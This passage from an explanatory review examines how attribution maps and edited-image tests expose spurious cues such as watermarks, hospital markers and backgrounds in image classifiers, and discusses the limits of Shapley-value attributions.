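| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The improvement is large, but the task was unusually easy. The researchers had planted one simple cue, and both errors clearly suggested it, so almost half the students found it without help. The students also knew about spurious cues from their studies. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. There was also no comparison group that looked at the photos twice without attributions, so the study can't show how much the attributions themselves contributed. Some of the change may have come from seeing the photos again, or from suspecting that a repeated question meant something was wrong.

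The same paper has better evidence from the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, where nobody planted the misleading words. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited online workers with no expertise in machine learning and showed them explanations of ten posts at a time. The workers marked words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes of work per classifier in total, accuracy had risen on the separate set of religious web pages. The workers did not know those pages existed, so they could not have chosen words to suit them. A word like "Posting" is easy to recognise as irrelevant, but cues in other kinds of data can be much harder to judge.

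### A watermark on the horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a cue that had gone unnoticed for almost a decade in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photos labelled with 20 kinds of object. They compared a deep network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small local patterns across a picture. For horses, the two had almost the same average precision (81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier), a measure of how well a model ranks pictures with the object above those without it.

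In maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, the network's highest scores fell on the horse and its rider, while the older classifier's fell on the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photos had a copyright watermark there, in both the training and test data. Lapuschkin and colleagues compare the classifier to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions.

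They confirmed the finding by editing photos. When they removed the watermark from a horse photo, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. The older classifier also correctly found no horse in a picture of a sports car on a meadow, but detected one after they added the watermark. These edits are stronger evidence than the maps, particularly since *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attributions highlight conspicuous features whether or not those features are informative.

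The older classifier relied on the surroundings for other objects too. It recognised boats mainly by the water below them. When the researchers gave it an image of a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane". The outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat", but there was strong evidence against "boat" elsewhere in the image.

### Sorting thousands of maps

Nobody can inspect a map for every photo in a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups similar maps so that a person has to examine only a few groups:

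1. Compute a relevance map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group the maps by similarity, using a standard method called spectral clustering.
4. Check how clearly the groups separate, and show the distinct ones to a person.

For the older classifier's horse photos, this produced four groups. In one, the high scores fell on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. In the remaining two, they fell on the watermark, with upright photos in one group and wide photos in the other. Separate groups therefore don't always reflect separate strategies, and a person still has to work out what the maps in each group have in common.

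SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the deep network, which had looked like the more sensible model. The network needed square inputs, so the software padded each photo by repeating its border pixels. In aeroplane photos, this padding was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed considerably.

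The training software added the padding, so even a careful search of the original photos would not have found it. Both cues also stayed near the edges of the picture, which probably made them easier to detect, because shrunken maps are easiest to group when their high scores fall in the same places.

### X-rays that identify the hospital

Medical images often carry traces of where they were taken. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a network trained on both could do well by recognising which hospital an image came from.

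AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital from the image. It was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH test images. The network's maps highlighted the corners of the images and, in some cases, a metal token that technicians put beside the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

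These maps explain the network that identified hospitals, not the one that detected pneumonia. They show that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia model used it. Zech and colleagues tested that by changing the training data. They built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. Only the rates at the two hospitals differed from group to group:

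| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training data. When they were very unequal, it scored much better at those hospitals and did worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the pattern is consistent with a model that uses the hospital as a cue.

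A model trained and used at a single hospital can still have this problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

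### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

During the pandemic, researchers built many neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical one in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Its 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, while its negative images came from an NIH collection of more than 112,000. Any consistent difference between the two sources, medical or not, would therefore predict the label.

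DeGrave and colleagues explained the disease model itself using expected gradients, the average that Gradient SHAP is based on. The resulting maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also highlighted the image edges, the patients' shoulders, and the letters or tokens marking left and right, which differed in style between the sources.

The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive patient. Any edit might change a network's output, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised the negative patient's odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive patient's odds more. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where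 shoulders usually appeared in positive images. This multiplied the odds by about 700, again more than almost all random patches did.

DeGrave and colleagues measured the overall effect of the spurious cues by testing the model at new hospitals. They estimated that it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They considered other explanations, but the loss persisted with simpler models and when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. Models trained on the Spanish data also did much worse elsewhere, even though the positive and negative images in that data came from the same region.

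A model that performs well on outside data may still be using a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) even at new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the old and new hospitals, a model could use sex as a cue at either. Outside testing detects only the cues that stop working on the new data, so attributions and edited images can still reveal shortcuts when the test results look good.

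*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes shortcuts as a major reason for the lack of clinically usable models that a review found a year into the pandemic.

### Tests that need no map

Some checks for spurious cues remove the evidence a model should rely on instead of using attribution. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes two examples. Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays, and some COVID-19 models performed just as well as before. Liu and colleagues used only the silent parts of recordings to classify people with and without Alzheimer's disease, with almost 100% accuracy. The Alzheimer's models were probably picking up differences in recording conditions. These tests didn't require anyone to guess the cue in advance, but they couldn't identify it precisely.

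Researchers can also test a dataset for a particular cue before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one property, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If such a network can separate patients with and without COVID-19, the dataset contains that shortcut. The tests found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Sharpness and contrast, like a sepia tint, can affect a whole image, so a map of important regions would not easily reveal them.

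### How much do ordinary classifiers rely on backgrounds?

The cases so far involve unusual datasets or deliberate mistakes, but in *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much ordinary image classifiers depend on backgrounds. They grouped some of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard photo collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, fish and vehicle. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from either another photo of the same class or a photo of a random class. The difference in accuracy between these two versions shows how much a misleading background affects the classifiers.

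They tested five networks trained on all of ImageNet and five trained only on the nine classes:

| | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, background from the same class | 70–85% | 76–91% |
| Accuracy, background from a random class | 56–78% | 54–78% |
| Gap for each network | 6–14 points | 13–22 points |

Comparing the altered photos with the originals would have exaggerated the effect of misleading backgrounds. A widely used network trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50, classified 96.2% of the originals correctly but only 76.3% of the objects on random backgrounds. Accuracy fell to 82.3% even when the new background came from the same class as the object, so cutting and pasting accounts for much of the loss. Only the remaining six points measure the effect of a misleading background.

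Xiao and colleagues also estimate that classifiers trained on their original photos needed the background to get about 35% of images right. They counted an image if the classifier recognised it in the original photo but failed when the object was placed on a random background. The editing itself probably caused some of those failures, so 35% may be too high.

Backgrounds chosen to fool a network are much more harmful than average ones. Xiao and colleagues deliberately searched for bad combinations and found that, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network predict the background's class instead. A single insect background made a network predict "insect" for about half of all the other objects. Because these figures describe worst cases, they matter more to someone worried about an attacker than to someone using the network for ordinary photos.

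More accurate networks seem to learn more about both objects and their backgrounds. In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) tested 32 networks on ImageNet photos with a white patch over the object. A small network recognised 0.9% of these photos, while the most accurate one recognised 5.9%. When the researchers instead kept the object and replaced the background, the more accurate networks lost less accuracy.

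### Backgrounds at different distances

Random backgrounds range from slightly odd to completely absurd for a given object, and Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured this variation in *How Far Is Too Far?*. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photos, filled the gaps with generated scenery, and pasted in objects from other photos. They judged how closely an object was related to a background using ten trained classifiers, each of which represents every class as a list of numbers. Two classes counted as close if their lists were similar on average across the classifiers.

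Accuracy fell steadily as the object and background became less related. It dropped by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest pairs to the most distant across 35 models. The models included CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, so training with language did not remove the effect. The trend remained after Bersch and colleagues accounted for the size and position of the pasted object.

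Six representative models also identified the missing object from the background alone 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one. The 13.3% accuracy is well above any in Sehwag and colleagues' table, but the two studies used different models and hid the object differently. Generated scenery looks more natural than a white patch and may preserve more of the original context.

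The results depend on how one defines "related". Bersch and colleagues found the same decline in accuracy when they measured distance with several other image models, but distances based on language or on a dictionary of word relationships gave different curves. For some backgrounds, accuracy instead rose as the object became less related to the scene. This happened more often in scenes with signs of human activity than in nature scenes, and the researchers do not know why. They also could not fully separate the effect of a strange combination of classes from the effect of an object looking wrong in its new surroundings.

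They also found that a vision transformer sometimes made the wrong prediction even when many patches pointed to the correct object. This type of network processes an image as a grid of patches and combines them into one prediction. A map showing evidence for the object in the patches could therefore look reassuring even when the background had more influence on the answer.

### From a suspicious score to a tested claim

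The successful investigations suggest a procedure for checking a model:

1. Compute attributions for many predictions, including correct ones, and group the similar maps.
2. Turn anything suspicious into a claim that could be wrong, such as "adding this watermark will raise the 'horse' score".
3. Edit some images to test the claim, removing the cue where it is present and adding it where it is absent.
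4. Make similar edits that leave the cue alone, to see how much any change disturbs the model.
5. Test the model on data where the cue and the label no longer go together.

The last step is necessary because a large effect in an edited image does not show how often the cue matters. Swapping the markers in two X-rays proved that the COVID-19 model responded to them, but not how much of its accuracy came from them. The Spanish X-rays showed how much performance the model lost at new hospitals, but not which cues caused the loss.

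If the claim holds up, developers can try to remove the cue and retrain. Xiao and colleagues did this for backgrounds in general by training a network on objects with random backgrounds. Its accuracy on such pictures was 17 points higher than that of a network trained on the originals. On backgrounds alone, its accuracy dropped to 15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. In two example maps, more of the high scores fell on the object. But the new network was less accurate on ordinary photos because it had lost background information that was often useful.

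Sehwag and colleagues point out that when a network relies on a background, it can be either using context sensibly or exploiting a bias in the data. People use context too. A small blurred shape on open water is probably a boat, and a model that did not use the water would be worse at recognising it. In Bersch and colleagues' tests, putting objects on plain backgrounds reduced accuracy by 12 to 16 points. The older classifier's reliance on water might be acceptable for a harbour camera but would be a serious problem in a shipyard, where many of the boats are on land.

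Even a cue that works everywhere can make a model useless for its purpose. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled with the condition therefore show a tube, and a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It might perform well at every hospital that treats patients this way but miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

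## Can attributions find a spurious cue that nobody suspects?

Snow, watermarks and hospital markers are easy to recognise as irrelevant once an attribution map highlights them. The published cases are also the ones where somebody noticed the cue, since a team that misses it has nothing to report. These cases therefore cannot show how often attributions fail. To measure that, researchers have to build models with known faults and check whether the explanations reveal them.

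A simpler test, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), checks whether a map depends on the model at all. One version replaces the network's learned settings with random numbers. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, so that it cannot learn what the classes look like. A map of what the original network learned should change a great deal in both cases. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, summarise the finding that some methods produce similar maps anyway. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the checks, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it sends gradients back through the layers, failed them. Passing shows only that a method's maps depend on the network, and such maps may still not help anyone find a fault.

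### Planting a cue and looking for it

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports the first systematic test of whether explanations reveal cues that the user does not know about. The researchers trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten dog breeds. In each case they added a cue to the training images of one class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

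To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and clean if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class.

They then produced maps with four methods based on gradients. Two were Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. The others were plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of an image. They compared the maps using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images and is close to 0 for unrelated ones:

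- **Known cue:** how closely a faulty network's map of an image with the cue matches an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high score is good.
- **Unknown cue:** how closely the maps of faulty and clean networks match on images without the cue. A high score is bad, because the faulty network's maps look normal.
- **False alarm:** how closely a clean network's map of an image with the cue matches the ideal map. A high score is bad, because the clean network does not rely on the cue.

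These are the scores for the hand X-rays:

| | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known cue, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Unknown cue, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Unknown cue, blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well when the network relied on it, but they also marked it when the network did not. With plain gradients, the match was 0.65 for faulty networks and 0.56 for clean ones. In the dog photos, clean networks scored higher than faulty ones, at 0.76 against 0.71. A developer who saw the tag highlighted in a single map could not have told whether the network was faulty. The blur hardly showed in the maps, even though the networks relied on it just as heavily.

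The scores for unknown cues are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues describe a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, so for three of the methods the faulty and clean networks produced rather different maps. A developer would struggle to use this difference as a warning sign, because they normally have only one network and no clean version to compare it with, and two clean networks might differ just as much.

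They advise explaining an image that contains the suspected cue, and explaining the score of the class that the cue predicts. This is sensible for confirming a suspicion, but someone who has never thought about the tag has no reason to choose that image or that class.

### What people conclude from the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge classifiers of dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told some participants about possible spurious cues and did not tell the others. Participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, or concept scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user has chosen to test, such as "hospital tag". They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from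 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

| Shown with the predictions | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The maps helped somewhat. People who had not been told about the cues gave the faulty model a 3 when they saw maps and a 4 when they saw only predictions. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided developer may well release the model. The only group that rejected the faulty model had both a warning and concept scores, which require someone to name the cue first.

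The husky study's results looked more encouraging, but its participants were students who had taken machine learning courses, and their task was unusually easy. About half of the 200 participants in this study had little or no familiarity with machine learning. Experts might do better, though a warning about the cues did not lower the rating given by people who saw SmoothGrad maps.

Two studies of professional tasks also give little reason for optimism. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure. Their accuracy was 73% without help and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Maps on the chest X-rays should have revealed the bias, but accuracy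 still fell by 9.1 points when the clinicians saw them, and the slightly smaller drop could have been due to chance. The other study, from 2026, covered 3,735 reviews of possible fraud cases. Explanations made the reviewers more confident but did not improve their performance.

### A trained detector can do better than people

Attribution maps may contain information that people cannot see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the human viewer with a classifier. Given an explanation, the classifier has to decide whether a faulty or a clean network produced it. An accuracy of 50% would mean it found nothing useful.

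The researchers used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes and three cues: a small square in the corner, a stripe, and random noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on those from the other 30, so it could not succeed by memorising particular networks.

| Cue | First collection (dSprites) | Second collection (3dshapes) |
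|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 99.6% |
| Noise | 72% | 98.7% |

These figures are for Integrated Gradients. The classifier did better than chance even on images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class associated with it. On the second collection, it was right at least 98% of the time on such images, although Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of the fault in the maps. They suggest that learning a spurious cue can change how a network processes unrelated classes.

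They also criticise the earlier similarity scores. In a toy example with a striped cue, a perfect set of maps scored 1.000 on the test for known cues, and maps of pure noise scored 0.965. This serious weakness in the measure makes the exact numbers in the 2022 hand X-ray tests less informative, but it does not affect the study of users.

This is a contrary result, but it does not quite show that attributions can find an unsuspected cue. The researchers trained each detector on maps from dozens of networks that had the fault it was meant to find. A developer who has one network and no idea what is wrong with it cannot do that. A detector trained on squares and stripes would be more useful if it could also recognise a hospital tag, but the experiments tested each cue separately. Photographs also vary far more than these shapes do.

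### A watermark that means nothing

The false alarms on clean networks suggest that a map may depend more on the picture than on what the network has learned. *Feature salience* tests this with a watermark. The researchers took 9,600 photos, half of cats and half of dogs, and made three training sets:

- a *linked* set, with a translucent logo on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats
- an *unlinked* set, with the logo on half of the dogs and half of the cats
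- an *unmarked* set, with no logo on any photo

The networks trained on the linked set did use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar test photos but 0.79 on photos where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the unlinked set scored about 0.89 on both.

The researchers then computed attribution maps for every test photo twice, once with the watermark and once without. They divided the average absolute score in the watermark's area by the average absolute score over the whole photo. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, whichever set the network was trained on. If the maps mainly showed what a network had learned, the ratio should have been much higher for the networks trained on the linked set.

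The table shows how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explained. The first column of figures covers all the networks, and the second covers only those from the linked and unlinked sets.

| Method | Whether the test photo had the watermark | Whether the watermark had been informative in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution (similar to guided backpropagation) | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% |
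| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, ε version | 67% | 3% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, αβ version | 54% | 3% |

The ratio was highest for networks trained without any watermarks, so novelty seems to matter too. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, also produced higher values where the watermark was.

Informative watermarks scored slightly higher than uninformative ones, and the difference was far too consistent to be chance. But it was too small to help a developer examining a single network.

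This weakens the map as evidence in the watermarked horses example, since a classifier that ignored the watermark might have produced a similar map. It does not overturn the finding, which also rested on edited photos. The deep network's maps also highlighted the horse more than the watermark, which would be surprising if conspicuousness alone determined what the maps highlight.

#### Reversing the colour scale

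A bright watermark could get high scores because its edges are sharp or because bright pixels have large values. To tell which, the researchers stored the same photos with the scale reversed, so that 0 meant brightest and 1 meant darkest. This kept the edges just as sharp but gave the watermark small values. They then trained new networks on these photos, which performed about as well as the earlier ones.

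Gradient SHAP and the ε version of layer-wise relevance propagation reversed the effect, giving the area lower scores with the watermark than without it. Integrated Gradients did the same, except on networks trained without watermarks, where the scores did not visibly change. Deconvolution and the αβ version still gave the watermark higher scores, which suggests that they respond more to edges.

At least part of this reversal comes from the reference input, which was zero for every pixel. Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's difference from the reference by the average slope of the output with respect to that pixel. Suppose the output rises by 0.5 for each unit of brightness, and a watermark pixel has a brightness of 0.9. On the usual scale its score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. On the reversed scale the pixel's value is 0.1 and the slope is −0.5, so the score is −0.05. The picture and the network's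 response are the same, but zero means black on one scale and white on the other, and each score is correct for its own reference. The experiment is therefore a good reason to distrust an all-zero reference, but weaker evidence that the attributions don't reflect what a network has learned.

A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photos of animals and vehicles. Brightness predicted the class in one training set, was unrelated to it in another and was the same for all photos in a third. For every method except deconvolution, the score of the brightness values mostly followed the test photo's brightness, regardless of the training set.

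#### How far the result goes

Ignoring the signs of the scores makes the methods look worse for some purposes. If half of the watermark's pixels score +0.01 and the other half −0.01, the watermark's total score is zero, but it looks important when the signs are ignored. A developer who added up the signed scores over the watermark, or treated it as a single feature, might have seen a clearer difference between the networks, but the published ratios are not enough to tell.

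A high score for an uninformative watermark can also correctly describe the network. The watermark covers part of the picture, and a network may use the watermark's pixels to infer what is underneath. The map would then correctly show that the network uses the watermark, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network treats it as a sign of "dog".

The test covered five methods with their default settings and one type of small image network. It did not include LIME, KernelSHAP or Grad-CAM, which work with larger regions or later layers. The link between watermark and class was also only moderate, and a cue that completely determined the label might have stood out more. Networks trained on the linked set still had an AUC of 0.86 on photos with no watermark, so they had also learned a lot about cats and dogs. Even so, most of the methods tested are in common use, and many people keep the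 default settings.

### Comparing the model with a reference model

If a conspicuous object attracts high scores from any network, one remedy is to compare the network under audit with others on the same images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called OSCAR, which uses three networks. The first is the network under audit, which might predict hair colour from photos of faces. The second also predicts hair colour, but it is trained on data in which men and women have a similar mix of hair colours. The third predicts gender.

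1. Compute a map for every test image with each network.
2. Divide the images into regions and rank the regions in each map.
3. Take each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Remove from the audited network's ranking whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict, and do the same to the gender network's ranking.
5. Calculate the correlation between what is left of the two.

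A high correlation means that the audited network differs from the balanced one by giving more weight to the regions that reveal gender. Regions that score highly in all three networks should largely drop out in step 4.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on networks trained on 10,000 photos, which included only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the type of network and the choice of regions. Regions in the lower part of the face contributed most. As the researchers added more of both groups to the training data, the correlation fell and eventually became negative. For chest X-rays, where the label was fluid around the lungs and the possible cue was sex, the correlation started between 0.76 and 0.92 and fell towards zero.

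The method also distinguishes a network that uses gender from one that merely contains information about it. A simple classifier could predict gender from the internal values of the biased hair-colour network with an AUC of 0.98, but it did almost as well (0.97) on the balanced network.

To check that the regions mattered, the researchers weakened the network's response to them when it made predictions. For one network, accuracy on the worst-served group of faces rose from 21% to 75%. Applying the same adjustments to other parts of the image left accuracy at about 21% on average. The X-ray results were much weaker, with accuracy rising from 26% to 30% for one network and falling slightly for another.

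OSCAR can find a cue that people cannot see, such as whatever reveals sex in a brain scan. But somebody has to suspect that the model is using sex, and each image has to be labeled with the person's sex. The images also have to be roughly aligned, so that the same region shows the same part of the body or face in each one.

#### More than one pattern

A single ranking for the whole dataset can hide a cue that appears in different places in different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the three-way comparison separately for each image. The audited network is compared with the network that predicts the suspected attribute and with the balanced network, and each comparison produces a map of where the two networks agree. The software then sorts these pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns, and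 a person looks at typical images for each.

The patterns helped find errors. The researchers estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used these rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained well over a fifth of the mistakes in datasets of faces, birds, X-rays, tissue samples and skin lesions.

They also hid parts of the images. For a ResNet that classified birds as land birds or water birds, hiding the regions linked to the task lowered accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, and hiding random regions lowered it by 8.7. Hiding the regions linked to the background raised accuracy by 1.3 points, but the gap between the best-performing and worst-performing groups did not shrink.

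Adjusting the network's internal values worked better. Suppressing the suspect regions and strengthening the task regions cut the gap for a chest X-ray model from 37 to 24 points. The improvement was only about 3 points for tissue samples, where the suspected cue was the hospital that supplied them. Differences in staining or scanning can affect an entire image, so there may be no particular region to suppress.

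The maps need careful reading because a region can also count as agreement when both networks rank it *lower* than expected. Like OSCAR, the method starts from a known attribute. Achara and colleagues suggest first using other software to find groups of images on which the model does badly, then testing what those images have in common. That would bring the method closer to finding a cue nobody suspected, but they have not tested the combination.

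### Looking in the training images

An ordinary attribution cannot highlight a cue that is missing from the input, even when its absence causes the error. Bacha and George added a red square to the corner of sheep photos, then trained a network to tell sheep from cows. On photos without the square, the network often mistook sheep for cows. They explained one of these errors with Grad-CAM, which mainly highlighted the sheep. That would reassure a developer, even though the network erred because the square was missing.

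The square was still there in the training photos. Training-data attribution scores each training example for its influence on a prediction. The version that Bacha and George use asks whether a small training step on one image would also improve the prediction for another:

$$S = \cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}),\ \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{train}})\bigr)$$

Here L is the loss, θ is the network's settings, and each gradient gives the direction in which changing the settings would raise the loss on that image. A score near 1 means the two images' gradients point in nearly the same direction, and a negative score means they point in opposing directions.

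For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with red squares. The researchers calculated how the influence score depended on each pixel of those training images, and the resulting map highlighted the square.

They checked such maps on a standard collection of small photos. They kept only the highest-scoring 20% of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network for one more step on the altered image. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% of the pixels instead, it rose by 0.083, so the maps do identify pixels that matter for training.

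The sheep example was a favourable test of the method. The test photos had no squares, so the errors had already shown that something was wrong, and a red square is easy to recognise as irrelevant. If the test photos had contained squares too, there might have been no errors to investigate. The 200-person study is another reason for caution, because people who saw influential training images gave the faulty and clean models the same rating.

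Shapley values can also score training data. Each training example is a player, and a coalition's payout is the performance of a model trained on it. Exact scores would require training a model on every possible subset, so methods such as DataShap, which Bacha and George mention, approximate them.

These scores depend on which images the developer uses to measure performance. If those images have no red squares, the marked sheep photos should score lower than ordinary sheep photos, and some might score below zero, because training on them gives the network a rule that fails on those images. If the images contain the same squares, the marked sheep photos will look like some of the most valuable examples in the dataset.

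## Does an attribution say how the model would respond to a changed input?

A refused loan applicant usually wants to know what would change the decision, but an attribution may not show this, even when the Shapley values are exact. Raising a feature with a positive score may not raise the output, and a feature with a score of zero may still matter for the prediction, although many users assume otherwise.

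Researchers have used attributions to infer how a model would respond to a changed input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials whose researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, the trial's measure of patient survival.

### A positive score when raising the feature lowers the output

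Even in a linear model, a feature can have a positive Shapley value when increasing it would lower the output. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that, under marginal removal, a feature's Shapley value in such a model is its coefficient multiplied by its difference from the average. Suppose each existing loan lowers a model's approval score by 0.1, applicants have three loans on average, and this applicant has one. The Shapley value for the number of loans is −0.1 × (1 − 3) = 0.2. It is positive because the applicant has fewer loans than average, but taking out another would lower the score.

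A user who knows the average can still recover the direction by dividing the Shapley value by the applicant's distance from that average, which gives 0.2 / −2 = −0.1. This works because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. In a nonlinear model, the slope near the applicant can be quite different from the slope between the applicant and the average.

### A zero score for the only feature that matters

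Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example that breaks the second reading. A model has two features, each 0 or 1 with equal chance and independent of the other, and these outputs:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1) the output is 1. Changing x2 leaves it at 1, while changing x1 moves it to 3/2. The Shapley values depend on four coalition values:

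- With neither feature known, the average of all four outputs is 3/4.
- With x1 known, the output is 1.
- With x2 known, the average of 3/2 and 1 is 5/4.
- With both known, the output is 1.

Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left[\left(1-\tfrac34\right)+\left(1-\tfrac54\right)\right] = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left[\left(\tfrac54-\tfrac34\right)+(1-1)\right] = \tfrac14$$

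Here x1 gets a Shapley value of zero even though changing it can change the prediction, while x2 gets all the credit even though changing it cannot. Learning that x1 is 1 raises the expected output by 1/4 when x2 is unknown and lowers it by 1/4 when x2 is known, so the two effects cancel. The null player axiom gives zero to any feature that never changes the payout, but a feature with a value of zero can still change the payout.

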